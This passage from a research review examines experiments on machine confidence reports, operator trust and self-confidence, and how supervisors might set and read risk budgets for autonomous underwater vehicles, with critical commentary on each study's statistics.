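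Both assessments are calculated. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) contrasts this with an earlier approach in which experts had to assign a confidence value to every scenario beforehand. Israelsen and colleagues list three further factors that should affect a machine's confidence: how well its model matches the world, how well it has understood what the user wants, and how it has performed in the past. They mostly leave methods for calculating these to future work. But the first factor matters most when a current pushes an underwater vehicle harder than its planner assumes.

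### When the report is wrong

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested what people do with inaccurate reports. They recruited 155 people online to take a simulated robot across a grid with hidden obstacles. Debris threw the robot off course when it was driving itself, and craters ended the mission. Participants could steer, let the robot drive, switch between the two at any time, or abandon the task. They started each task with five points and lost all five for a failure, three for giving up and a tenth of a point for each move they made by hand.

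Before some tasks, the robot announced an outcome assessment on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants the assessment came from 100 simulations of the task, and for others the software picked it at random. The researchers also varied how the robot drove. It followed its best plan for some participants and chose its moves at random half the time for others.

Teams failed less often when the robot gave a calculated confidence report than when it gave none. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and put its size at 0.22 on a scale where 0 means no association, but the test statistic and sample size they report imply about 0.15, which is small. Their test also treats 904 tasks as independent, although each participant contributed several, so it overstates the certainty of the result. Participants abandoned more tasks when they saw a report, perhaps because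 it showed that the route was difficult. Some of the fall in failures may therefore come from abandoned tasks rather than completed ones.

The calculated reports produced no significant rise in trust. The p-value was 0.06 for ratings of the robot's capability and 0.25 for ratings of its reliability. Good driving raised both ratings by at least one standard deviation. Conlon and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire missed part of the effect, because participants may have rated how well the robot drove and ignored how well it predicted its own driving. A vehicle with a risk budget raises the same difficulty, since a supervisor might trust its steering but doubt the percentages it reports.

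Conlon and colleagues measured reliance as the robot's moves minus the participant's moves, divided by the total. If the robot made 30 moves and the participant 10, reliance was 0.5. Participants left more of the driving to the robot when it reported "fair", "good" or "very good" confidence than when it reported "bad" or "very bad". They tended to do so whether or not the report was accurate. The test for this pooled calculated and random reports, so it doesn't show exactly how closely people followed the random ones.

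Participants had little chance to discover that a report was worthless. They rated their trust after groups of four tasks, and four successes or failures provide very little evidence of whether a robot's confidence is justified.

Israelsen and colleagues propose checking the reports with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A vehicle that always predicts a 95% chance of success scores about 0.05 if it fails one mission in 20 and about 0.18 if it fails one in five. Lower is better, but a low score shows only that the predictions are accurate, so a vehicle that predicts certain failure and always fails gets a perfect score of zero.

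Israelsen and colleagues also warn that a machine's self-assessment depends largely on its own model of the task, so a flawed model can make it both wrong and confident. A report made before the mission can also become outdated, so they suggest that the vehicle recalculate its chances when it observes events that are very unlikely under its model. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* applies a related method to an uncrewed surveillance aircraft and finds that it can detect changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve its mission. The paper argues that such reports would calibrate operators' trust, but its results concern the method's accuracy and the computation it requires.

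### Confidence in advice

In these experiments, people decided whether a machine should carry out a task. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. They weighed travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and adjusted for conditions such as rain. A decision aid that was right 75% of the time recommended one of the two vehicles, and the students decided whether to accept its advice.

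Every student worked with low transparency for 100 missions and high transparency for the other 100. With low transparency, the display showed the weight the aid gave each factor. With high transparency, it also showed how the aid had calculated the scores, so a careful student could spot a missing condition or a wrong number. About half the students also saw a label rating the aid's confidence in its advice as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the aid's accuracy matched those figures.

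| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency | Confidence not shown | Confidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% | 88% | 89% |
| Incorrect advice rejected | 72% | 73% | 73% | 72% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s | 11.3 s | 11.1 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.52 | 4.24 | 4.44 | 4.32 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 | 2.44 | 2.57 |

High transparency significantly increased trust and significantly improved every other measure except the rejection of incorrect advice. Showing confidence had no significant overall effect on any measure.

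The acceptance and rejection rates suggest that students chose the better vehicle on roughly 86.5% of missions with high transparency and 82.5% with low transparency. The aid alone would have been right on 75%. In 20 practice missions without the aid, the students were right 83% of the time. With low transparency, they therefore did no better with the aid than without it, even though the practice missions were their first attempts at the task.

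The confidence labels did affect behaviour from one mission to the next:

| Students who saw the labels | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Incorrect advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.47 | 4.18 |
| Accuracy of the aid alone | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy of student and aid (estimated from the rates above) | 82% | 88% |

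A high-confidence label made students quicker to agree, whether the advice was right or wrong. Their ability to tell good advice from bad did not change significantly. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the labels had no overall effect because each label appeared equally often and the shifts cancelled out. On the high-confidence missions, students would have done slightly better by accepting all the advice, because overriding it lost them more right answers than it gained.

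A confidence display should be more useful when its levels are further apart. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their results with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. High-confidence advice was right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice only 25%. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less prone to accept bad advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Some of them rejected all low-confidence advice, which was a good rule even though a quarter of that advice was right. If low-confidence advice were right 60% of the time, the same rule would reject more good advice than bad.

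The students Tatasciore and colleagues tested also had no other work to do. The researchers note that graded warnings helped in earlier studies where participants had a second task, perhaps because those participants had less time to check the advice themselves. A person supervising six vehicles might therefore rely on a confidence report more than the students did, which could help or harm.

### Checking advice when more is at stake

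Loft and colleagues gave people a similar task, assigning unmanned vehicles to missions with the help of a fallible aid. The researchers varied how much money participants stood to lose on each decision. Participants could check the aid's advice with a calculator, but paid a financial penalty each time.

When more was at stake, participants checked more often, rejected more of the incorrect advice and reported a higher workload. This is roughly what a designer would want, because participants put the extra effort into the decisions where mistakes mattered most.

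Loft and colleagues also compared two levels of transparency. Greater transparency did not make decisions more accurate or change workload, but people checked less and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions. Loft and colleagues count both effects as benefits, and in their task they were, since checks cost money and accuracy did not suffer. In a different task, less checking could be harmful. For example, a supervisor might stop comparing the vehicle's recorded position error with the planner's assumption because the screen already showed a detailed percentage. She would then lose her best chance of noticing that the percentage was wrong.

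The results on transparency don't all agree. Tatasciore and colleagues found a gain in accuracy, but Loft and colleagues did not. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Bhaskara and others in which people with a more transparent aid accepted more of its bad advice. The displays differed between the studies, so "more transparency" did not always mean the same information.

### Words or percentages

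Conlon and colleagues' robot and the students' decision aid both described their confidence in words. A designer could also express a risk budget in words, for example by telling the supervisor that there is "almost no chance" of losing the vehicle. Bartneck and Moltchanova (2020), in *Expressing uncertainty in Human-Robot interaction*, tested how people read such phrases. They asked 297 native English speakers to translate 16 phrases into percentages and percentages back into phrases. Many of the phrases appeared in sentences about driving, such as the chance that an autonomous vehicle harms other people on the road. Other sentences made the participant the driver or described a good outcome.

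People agreed fairly well on the order of the phrases at the extremes and in the middle, but much less on the order of the others. Given a phrase, a statistical model could predict a person's chosen percentage exactly about half the time, and to within ten percentage points about 80% of the time. Bartneck and Moltchanova conclude that only the distinction between above and below even odds seems reliable.

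Such errors would be very large for a risk budget. When the question was about likelihood, the model matched "almost no chance" to every percentage below 15%, which in the survey's steps of ten meant only 0% and 10%. A supervisor who read the phrase as 10% would expect to lose twice as many vehicles as her 5% limit allows, or ten times as many if the limit was 1%. A fall in the remaining budget from 5% to 3.3% would probably not change the phrase.

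Asking about certainty instead of likelihood caused further confusion, because "almost certain" and "almost no chance" both express great certainty about the outcome. People read "probably not" as about 30% in a sentence about driving and about 70% when the phrase appeared on its own. Bartneck and Moltchanova advise against negative phrases and recommend giving a number alongside the words.

People chose very similar percentages whether the outcome was good or bad. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people read a phrase about a collision much as they read the same phrase about fuel. But participants were filling in a survey, not riding in the vehicle, and Bartneck and Moltchanova point out that understanding a probability is different from acting on it.

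### When the number runs down

Participants gave the robot more control when it reported high confidence, and students agreed more readily with an aid that did the same. Supervisors will probably respond to risk budgets in the same way, acting on the percentage a planner displays even when its error model is wrong.

A remaining risk budget, though, can mislead a supervisor even when the planner is right. Low machine confidence means the vehicle is likely to do badly on the task ahead, so it makes sense to take over or check more carefully. But a budget can be low when the water ahead is open, as it was at the end of the canyon survey, because it shows only how much of the allowance is left. A supervisor who responded to a low budget as Conlon and colleagues' participants responded to "bad" confidence would take the controls during the safest part of the mission.

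The better dispatch decisions in the truck experiment may not carry over either. The assessments were able to help because they differed from one delivery to the next. A risk budget tends to remove these differences, because the planner adjusts each route to fit the same limit. An easy canyon and a difficult one might both have a planned risk of 5%, and the difficulty would show up in a longer route or fewer measurements. To decide which survey to launch, the supervisor would need to see what each is likely to achieve as well as its risk.

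Small probabilities are harder to check against experience. The students' labels stood for 60% and 90%, and after every mission they learned whether the aid had been right. Risk budgets of 5% and 2% differ by three losses in a hundred missions. Few supervisors will ever see that difference, so most would have to take it largely on trust.

An experimenter could test whether supervisors confuse a spent budget with low confidence by giving them two missions with the same small balance left, one with open water ahead and one with a narrow channel. If supervisors intervened equally often in both, they would be treating the balance as a measure of the danger ahead.

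## Experiments on who chooses the machine's attitude to risk

People in the confidence experiments only read a number from the machine, but a supervisor with a risk budget also chooses one. The closest experiments either let operators change what a planner optimizes for or had people work with a robot whose attitude to risk someone else had fixed. No one in these experiments set a limit on the probability of failure.

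### Letting operators set the planner's priorities

Many planners rank plans with an objective function, a formula that scores each plan on quantities such as area covered or fuel burned. Designers usually fix the weight of each quantity in advance. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators change the weights during a mission. Users of the adverb palette, by contrast, mixed their preferences to pick a path.

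Thirty students and researchers each supervised four simulated vehicles: two surveillance aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles searched for moving targets and tracked them, and the operator approved any missile launch. The planner proposed schedules, which operators could accept, modify or reject. Each operator used one of three interfaces:

- fixed priorities, which the designers had chosen
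- one priority at a time, from a list of five: covering area, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel
- any combination of the five, with equal weight

A selected priority had a weight of 1 and an unselected one a weight of 0.05. The exception was destroying targets, which had a weight of 0 when unselected so that the planner could not plan an attack without the operator's permission. Each operator completed two 20-minute missions. The orders stayed the same in one mission, while in the other new orders arrived every five minutes and might, for example, put tracking ahead of searching.

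The three groups did not differ significantly in the area they searched, the targets they found, the time they kept targets in view or the number they destroyed. With about ten people per group, though, the experiment could have missed all but very large differences.

Operators who could combine priorities were better than those with fixed priorities at reclassifying unknown targets when new intelligence arrived. In the mission with changing orders, they also answered two of the messages faster. Clare and colleagues take these results as signs of better situation awareness and more spare attention. Operators with the extra control were not measurably busier and did not report a higher workload.

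Operators limited to one priority had mixed results. They found more targets than the other groups in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when their orders put searching first. But three of them destroyed a target while their orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. By chance alone, all three rule-breakers would fall in the same group about 9% of the time. These operators also changed the planner's priorities 28 times per mission on average, compared with 12 times for operators who could combine them. Clare and colleagues suspect that adjusting the priorities so often increased the chance of error.

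The operators who could combine priorities gave their own performance and confidence the highest ratings, although their missions went no better by the main measures. Ratings of the planner's schedules did not differ significantly. The tests treat 60 ratings from 30 people as independent, which overstates the certainty of these results.

The study had no separate trust questionnaire, and its confidence rating seems to measure self-confidence more than trust in the planner. Clare and colleagues still suggest that this kind of control can help operators develop trust, but their participants' comments are less encouraging. One operator who could combine priorities wrote of the planner, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things".

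### Control or better settings

Even if the missions had clearly improved, it would have been unclear whether operators worked better because they had control or because they chose better weights than the designers had. Clare and colleagues leave this question open. They also acknowledge that the comparison was somewhat unfair to operators with fixed priorities, who could not adjust the planner when their orders changed.

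A risk budget would make the two explanations easier to separate, because the supervisor can choose the limit once, before launch. An experimenter could let one supervisor choose a limit, say 3%, and assign the same limit to a second supervisor for the same mission. The vehicles would follow the same routes, so any difference in the supervisors' trust or self-confidence would come from having chosen the limit. To measure the effect of the limit itself, the experimenter could assign different limits to two other supervisors.

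Clare and colleagues also describe an experiment by Forest and others in which six people planned missions for several unmanned aircraft. Some interfaces let them change the weights of five factors: target value, risk, missile use, distance and mission time. Their instructions encouraged them to maximise target value and keep missions short. By those two measures, the best plans came from an interface that did not let them change the weights.

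Participants said afterwards that they had applied their own risk tolerances, so a slower plan may have been what a cautious participant wanted. A score that covers only speed and target value will make such a participant look like a poor planner. Participants rated the interface with the most control highest, and they trusted the planner's solutions more when they used it. With only six participants, the study can't establish much.

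An earlier experiment, which used the same simulator as Clare and colleagues, gives a better idea of what people can add to a planner. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, compared nine participants with one operator who accepted every schedule and created no search tasks unless told to. The nine changed about 30% of the planner's schedules and found up to 50% more targets, but they did not improve on its performance in tracking or destroying targets.

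Those figures probably overstate what an ordinary operator would add. Cummings and colleagues selected the nine from 31 participants because they responded to the planner's prompts as instructed, and they also performed better than the other 22. Still, the pattern is plausible. People helped decide where to look, while the planner was already good at precise scheduling. The supervisor of the canyon survey is likewise well placed to judge what a measurement is worth, but she would be much worse than the planner at dividing 5% among hundreds of time steps.

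More trust would not necessarily improve the results, either. In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare (2013) found that people who often played video games tended to overtrust the automated scheduler. Gamers primed to trust it less performed 10% better than those primed to trust it more. If choosing a risk limit made supervisors like these trust the planner more, they could perform worse.

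### Robots with a fixed attitude to risk

A robot's attitude to risk affects how it chooses between a safe option and a gamble. Suppose it can take 10 points for certain or accept a 50% chance of 20 points and a 50% chance of nothing. Both options are worth 10 points on average. A risk-averse robot takes the certain 10 points, a risk-seeking robot gambles, and a risk-neutral robot has no preference.

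Bridgwater, Giuliani and colleagues (2020), in *Examining profiles for robotic risk assessment*, tested whether people trust some of these attitudes more than others. They compared risk-averse, risk-seeking and risk-neutral robots with one that approached risk as a human would. Forty participants supervised a robot in a virtual nuclear site as it made risky decisions. They could question the robot about a decision, question it further, and then accept or change the decision. Their pay depended on performance, so that the risks had some consequence.

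Participants trusted the risk-seeking robot significantly less than the risk-averse, risk-neutral and human-like robots, and trust did not differ significantly among those three. Bridgwater and colleagues had proposed that a human approach to risk would increase trust, but the results do not clearly support this. They advise engineers to avoid risk-seeking robots in hazardous settings and to choose among the other three on grounds other than trust. The second recommendation goes a little far, since a study of 40 people could easily miss modest differences in trust.

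It is also unclear whether participants disliked the risk-seeking robot's attitude or the money its gambles could cost them. A risk-averse robot can cost people money too, by passing up gambles that would have paid off on average, but a missed gain is much harder to notice than a loss. Similarly, the supervisor of a survey vehicle will notice if it sinks but may never learn what a more cautious route left unmeasured.

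A risk budget does not determine the planner's attitude to risk. A risk-seeking vehicle could take every gamble that fits under a 5% limit, while a risk-averse one could leave most of the budget unused. If Bridgwater and colleagues' result applies to autonomous vehicles, supervisors would trust the risk-seeking vehicle less even though both obeyed the limit. Supervisors might also be more forgiving of gambles they had authorised themselves, but the study did not test this because participants did not choose the robot's risk profile.

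Bridgwater and colleagues also found that how much participants questioned the robot's decisions was not an accurate measure of trust. People may ask for an explanation because they doubt a decision or because they want to understand it. In a trial of a risk budget, the number of times supervisors asked why the balance had fallen would be just as ambiguous.

### Robots that guess a person's attitude

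A robot can plan around a model of its partner's attitude to risk instead of asking how much risk they will accept. In *What If I'm Wrong?*, Smith and Zhang studied what happens when that model is wrong. They summarise the work in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025).

Researchers trained two robot policies in advance, one to work with risk-averse partners and the other with risk-seeking partners. Each participant played seven games with a robot, in which the two pursued a shared goal and could take risks along the way. The analysis covered 38 participants. Some played with a robot trained for their own attitude to risk, and others with one trained for the opposite attitude.

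The wrong model significantly reduced the teams' rewards and the number of tasks they completed. Games took longer, participants rated the robot as less trustworthy, and their trust fell over time. The robot also worked against its partner's wishes, as teams with a risk-averse person took more risks when the robot had the wrong model, and teams with a risk-seeking person took fewer. The summary gives no effect sizes, so it does not show how much trust people lost.

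Smith and Zhang could not give people an attitude to risk, so they told some participants that a large penalty was likely and others that a small penalty was unlikely. Avoiding a large, likely penalty makes sense even for a risk-neutral person, so participants who did so may not have been especially averse to risk. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a mismatch between the risk a robot takes and the risk its partner would accept than about differences in temperament. Smith and Zhang also excluded eight people who did not respond to the instructions as intended, which probably made the contrast between the groups sharper than it would be among ordinary users.

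The comparison was between right and wrong models, with no robot whose partner had stated a limit, so it can't show whether asking people works better than guessing. A related paper, *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, describes an agent that adjusts to a partner whose attitude to risk it does not know at the start. In simulations, it coordinated better with such partners and followed their risk preferences more closely than an agent that assumed its partner was rational. Real partners may be harder to learn from, especially if a supervisor's attitude changes after a near miss.

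With a risk budget, the supervisor sets the maximum risk, so the planner does not have to estimate it. The budget does not specify when a risk is worth taking, so the planner's choices within the limit can still differ from the ones she would make.

### Whether people choose as a planner would

An expected-cost planner multiplies the cost of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results and picks the plan with the lowest total. In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested whether people choose paths this way.

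The 82 participants, most of them engineers, were asked to imagine shopping for a grocery delivery service during the COVID-19 pandemic. They chose among three paths to the milk. The 20-minute path passed the fewest sick people, the ten-minute path passed more, and the five-minute path passed the most. For each sick person on a path, participants saw how ill that person was and the percentage chance of being coughed at. They made nine choices, with different illnesses and percentages each time.

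Suresh and colleagues scored the longest path 0, the middle one 0.5 and the shortest 1. They then measured the average gap between each participant's choices and those of three models:

| Model | How it treats risk | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Expected risk | Minimises average cost | 0.4 |
| Conditional value at risk | Can also give extra weight to the worst outcomes | 0.3 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | Can also be insensitive to risk | 0.2 |

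No participant matched the expected-risk model in all nine trials. On average, participants leaned towards the faster, riskier paths, with a score of 0.60, but individual averages ranged from 0 to 1.

The design of the comparison favours prospect theory. For each participant, Suresh and colleagues measured the gap between the person's choices and expected, risk-averse and risk-insensitive behaviour. They scored prospect theory on the smallest of the three gaps, because it can represent all three kinds of behaviour, but scored the expected-risk model on only one. Prospect theory could therefore never do worse than the other models, even for someone who chose paths at random. A fairer test would fit each model to some of a person's choices and then see how well it predicted the rest.

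The mismatch with expected risk also has more than one possible explanation. The researchers deliberately left the consequences of being coughed at vague, so there was no single correct number of minutes to give up to avoid a cough. A participant who cared more about time than the model's weighting implied would choose differently from it, even while weighing outcomes and probabilities consistently. The result shows that a planner with one fixed weighting of time against risk will not suit everyone. It is much weaker evidence that people can't reason about probability.

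Participants' scores on a general risk-taking questionnaire had almost no relationship to the paths they chose (p = 0.936), so a designer who set a supervisor's risk budget from a personality test would probably get it wrong. When Suresh and colleagues asked participants how they would like to explain their intentions to a robot, 14 of the 82 saw no point in doing so and thought the robot should adapt to them. A risk budget doesn't give users that option, because someone has to enter a number.

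### What a planner does with 1%

Prospect theory gives one reason why the number might not produce the route a supervisor wants. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, people choose as though they replaced each probability, p, with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman's typical estimate of γ was 0.69, which gives a 1% chance a weight of about 0.04. A person with this weighting would give a 1% chance of loss about four times the weight that an expected-cost planner gives it.

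Suppose a supervisor considers losing her vehicle as bad as 1,000 extra minutes of travel. She enters a 1% limit, and three routes satisfy it:

| Route | Travel time | Chance of loss | Time plus average cost of loss | Time plus cost of loss with prospect-theory weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60 min | 1% | 70 min | 100 min |
| Middle | 64 min | 0.4% | 68 min | 86 min |
| Wide | 74 min | 0.1% | 75 min | 82 min |

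All three routes meet the supervisor's limit, so a planner that minimises travel time within that limit gives her the direct route. An expected-cost planner picks the middle one, which takes four minutes longer and cuts the average cost of loss by six. If her choices follow the formula, the supervisor prefers the wide route and likes the direct route least.

The gap between the direct and middle routes doesn't depend on prospect theory, because it arises from the planner's hard limit. A planner with such a limit gives no weight to risk below it, so it would accept the direct route even if that saved only one second. The supervisor may have meant that she would tolerate up to 1% risk if the mission needed it, but the planner may use the full 1% for a trivial gain.

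Engineers can reduce this problem by keeping the limit and also adding a penalty for risk below it. In Ayton and colleagues' planner for underwater vehicles, scientists similarly decide beforehand how much risk a given reward justifies. But the supervisor must then choose the size of the penalty, and prospect theory raises the question of what size she should want. She might regard her strong reaction to a 1% risk as a mistake and prefer the expected-cost route once she saw the calculation. Or she might have good reasons for caution that the 1,000-minute figure doesn't include, such as the end of a research programme if the vehicle sank.

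The formula is only a rough guide, because its parameters describe typical choices between gambles for money and people vary widely. Suresh and colleagues' participants leaned towards the riskier paths, so a designer can't assume that every supervisor will want a safer route than the planner offers.

How supervisors enter the limit may matter too. Clare and colleagues let operators only switch priorities on or off because people estimating a number tend to start from the first value they see and adjust it too little. This bias is harder to avoid with a risk budget, which is itself a number. If the entry box first shows 5%, a supervisor may settle on 3%, but if it first shows 0.5%, she may settle on 1%.

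Showing her the routes before she commits would probably help more than a better default. With the table, she could enter 0.1% and the planner would take the wide route she wanted. But on the next dive, the same 0.1% might rule out the canyon altogether, so she would need to see the routes again.

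## Experiments on how stakes change trust and self-confidence

After a supervisor sets a risk limit and accepts a route, she still has to decide whether to let the vehicle steer itself or steer it herself. Her decision depends on how capable she thinks she and the vehicle each are. It may also change when she has more to lose, or when she has heard beforehand how dangerous such vehicles are.

### Trust minus self-confidence

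Many researchers assume that people rely on a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and otherwise do the work by hand. John Lee and Neville Moray turned this idea into a formula in 1994, two years after Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). In simplified form, it is

share of control left to the machine = φ × (previous share) + A₁ × (trust − self-confidence) + A₂ × (personal bias) + random variation

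The φ term represents habit, since people who have been steering by hand tend to continue. A₁ and A₂ are weights, and the bias is a person's general leaning towards manual control. A later model by Gao and Lee adds a threshold. A preference for automatic or manual control builds up gradually, and the operator switches only when it passes the threshold.

Suppose a supervisor rates her trust in the vehicle at 60 out of 100 and her confidence in her own steering at 50. A new display shows her the nearest rocks and the remaining risk budget, and her trust rises to 75. Because she can now see the rocks, her self-confidence also rises, to 65. The difference is still 10, so the formula predicts she will leave the vehicle in charge as often as before.

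A risk display also shows the operator the vehicle's risk but not her own, and she needs both to decide whether to take over. If the vehicle has a 5% chance of hitting a rock and she would have an 8% chance, she should leave it in control, but seeing only the 5% might frighten her into taking over. Her own risk could be estimated from past missions, as long as the comparison accounts for where she and the vehicle were each in control. If she takes over only in narrow channels, she may hit more rocks per hour than the vehicle even though she is the better pilot there.

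Williams and colleagues cite two studies that do not fit the standard account. In one, people doing a signal-detection task relied on an automatic system even though they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. The other suggested that operators with high trust and high self-confidence tend to prefer more automation.

### A model in which each affects the other

Williams and colleagues therefore built a model that does not reduce trust and self-confidence to a single difference. Each can be low or high, which gives four possible states of mind. Nobody can observe these states directly, so the model estimates them from what people do and report:

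- After each round of a task, a person may move to another state. The probability depends on her current trust and self-confidence, on whether her results improved, and on how the machine behaved.
- Her probability of relying on the machine depends on both trust and self-confidence.
- Her probability of reporting high self-confidence depends only on her self-confidence.

The data came from an online game in which each person played ten rounds, steering a penguin past six obstacles in each. Before every round they chose whether to switch on an "automation assistant", and afterward they rated their trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100. The assistant multiplied their mouse movements by a factor between 0.7 and 1.5, which changed after the fifth round. Of the 367 people who finished, the researchers removed 27 who seemed not to be trying.

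The model has 152 adjustable parameters and predicts reliance moderately well. Given one round in which somebody used the assistant and one in which somebody did not, it assigns the higher probability of use to the correct round 72% of the time. Using only the difference between rated trust and rated self-confidence identifies the correct round 58% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because Williams and colleagues fitted it to the same 340 people. But when they fitted it to half of them and tested it on the other half, it did only about 3% worse on their measure of fit, so it does not seem badly overfitted.

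The model gives these probabilities that a person uses the assistant:

| | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 51% | 10% |
| High trust | about 50% | 89% |

Trust strongly affects whether self-confident people rely on the machine, but it has almost no effect on people with low self-confidence. In the model, someone with high trust and low self-confidence is about as likely to rely on the machine as not, whereas the standard account predicts that she would rely on it most of all.

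The two accounts also make different predictions about the new display. If it raised both trust and self-confidence from low to high, the model predicts that reliance would rise from 51% to 89%, while the difference formula predicts little or no change. Players who trusted the assistant more also tended to be more confident in themselves, so a display could plausibly affect both.

The table is weaker evidence about trust than it looks. Williams and colleagues labeled hidden states "high trust" partly because people relied more in them, so the link between trust and reliance is built into the labels. For people with low self-confidence, reliance is nearly the same in both states, so there is little basis for deciding which one to call "high trust".

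In the model, players with low trust and low self-confidence almost always moved to high trust when their results got worse. Williams and colleagues infer that these players blamed themselves rather than the assistant, and suggest that people with low self-confidence may find it harder to calibrate their trust. This is more worrying for designers, because a supervisor who reacted the same way would trust her vehicle more after a bad mission. However, the estimated probabilities of this change are all 98% or more, which is suspiciously high for human behaviour, and they may rest on few cases.

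### When there is more to lose

The penguin players received $1.34 for taking part, so a collision cost them very little. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a report on research funded by the US Air Force, describes an experiment with more money at stake. Thirty people received $50 each. Some would lose $10 of it if they scored below a set standard, and the others would lose $40. Each person used four simulated drones to keep enemies out of a no-fly area for seven minutes, while an automated partner guarded the other side with four more.

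Participants with $40 at stake intervened more often on their partner's side, and fewer enemies got through. Shaw treats the interventions as a sign of low trust and concludes that high stakes may lead operators to rely too little on automation and give themselves unnecessary work.

The scoring rule allows a rough test of that conclusion. For each of the more valuable targets on the partner's side, the participant earned 50 points if the partner destroyed it and 30 if she destroyed it herself, and she lost 30 if it got through. Intervening therefore lowered her score by 20 points if the partner would have succeeded and raised it by 60 if the partner would have failed. On average, it raised her score whenever the partner's chance of missing was above 25%, and the threshold was the same for the less valuable targets. More enemies got through on the partner's side than on the participant's,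 so some of the interventions may well have been worthwhile.

The results are also unclear. Shaw describes performance as better at high stakes but says that the high-stakes participants did not score significantly higher. Both statements could be true, because destroying a target on the partner's side earned fewer points, but Shaw reports no test statistics for either. With only 30 participants, chance could easily produce a moderate difference between the groups.

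Even if the rise in interventions is real, it may not reflect lower trust. A participant with $40 at stake may trust her partner as much as one with $10 at stake does, but try harder. She may also have become more confident in herself. Loft and colleagues' participants likewise checked an aid's advice more often when they stood to lose more, which is reasonable.

Two supervisors with the same 5% risk budget may therefore behave quite differently if one vehicle costs ten times as much as the other. Both would see the same probability on the screen, but the supervisor of the expensive vehicle would probably step in more. To isolate the effect of the budget, an experimenter would have to keep the value of the vehicle constant.

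### What people hear before a ride

*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* tested what happens when people learn about the danger in advance. The researchers randomly divided 70 people into three groups. One group heard that self-driving vehicles have 9.1 accidents per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers. Another heard that human error causes 94% of serious crashes and that automation could save lives. The third heard nothing about risk. Everyone then watched recordings of two real automated rides, in random order. In one, the car drove perfectly. In the other, it failed to get through a construction zone and received wrong instructions from its remote support team.

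The information had a strong effect before the rides. It accounted for about 43% of the variation in trust (F(2,67) = 24.94, p < 0.001), and all three groups differed significantly from one another in the expected direction. After the rides, the groups no longer differed significantly in perceived risk (F(2,67) = 0.59, p = 0.555), and the information had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.745). What the car did mattered far more:

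| Information beforehand | Trust after the faulty ride (1 to 7) | Trust after the perfect ride (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 3.22 | 5.12 |
| None | 3.39 | 5.18 |
| Low risk | 3.49 | 5.35 |

The researchers used different questionnaires before and after the ride, so the study doesn't quite show that experience removed the effect of the information. The earlier questionnaire was about trust in automated vehicles, and the later one was about the ride that people had just watched. A participant could think well of one ride and still consider such vehicles dangerous.

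The later test of trust also controlled for the trust people reported just after hearing the information. If the warning lowered someone's trust then and kept her later ratings lower, the analysis would attribute the later drop to her earlier trust instead of the warning. In the table, the low-risk group still trusts the car about a quarter of a point more than the high-risk group. With groups of this size, that gap could be chance or a small lasting effect.

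Participants also watched on a monitor and were never in danger. Still, trust differed about seven times as much between the two rides as the remaining difference between the groups, so a general warning probably matters less than watching the car fail. A run of safe returns may likewise influence a supervisor more than the percentage she saw before launch.

Information about a particular machine may be more useful than statistics about its whole class. In another experiment in Shaw's report, 161 students supervised four simulated aircraft that identified targets as enemies or friends. For some students, one aircraft was right only 70% of the time and the other three were always right. Students who received no accuracy figures trusted all four about equally. Those who were told each aircraft's accuracy in advance, and learned after every answer whether they had been right, matched their trust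 more closely to each aircraft's accuracy. But their results improved only slightly, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the figures and the feedback because the same students received both. If several vehicles share a risk budget, a supervisor would probably do better with a figure for each vehicle than with a single total.

Trust can also affect how much risk people will accept. *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers* reports four studies from China and South Korea, in which participants wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. When the researchers described the two as equally safe, people accepted less risk from the self-driving vehicle because they trusted it less. By the same ratio, an owner who accepted a 5% chance of loss with a human pilot would accept only 1% to 1.25% from an autonomous vehicle. If supervisors with higher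 risk budgets trusted their vehicles more, their trust might therefore have led to the higher budgets.

### Whose fault the error was

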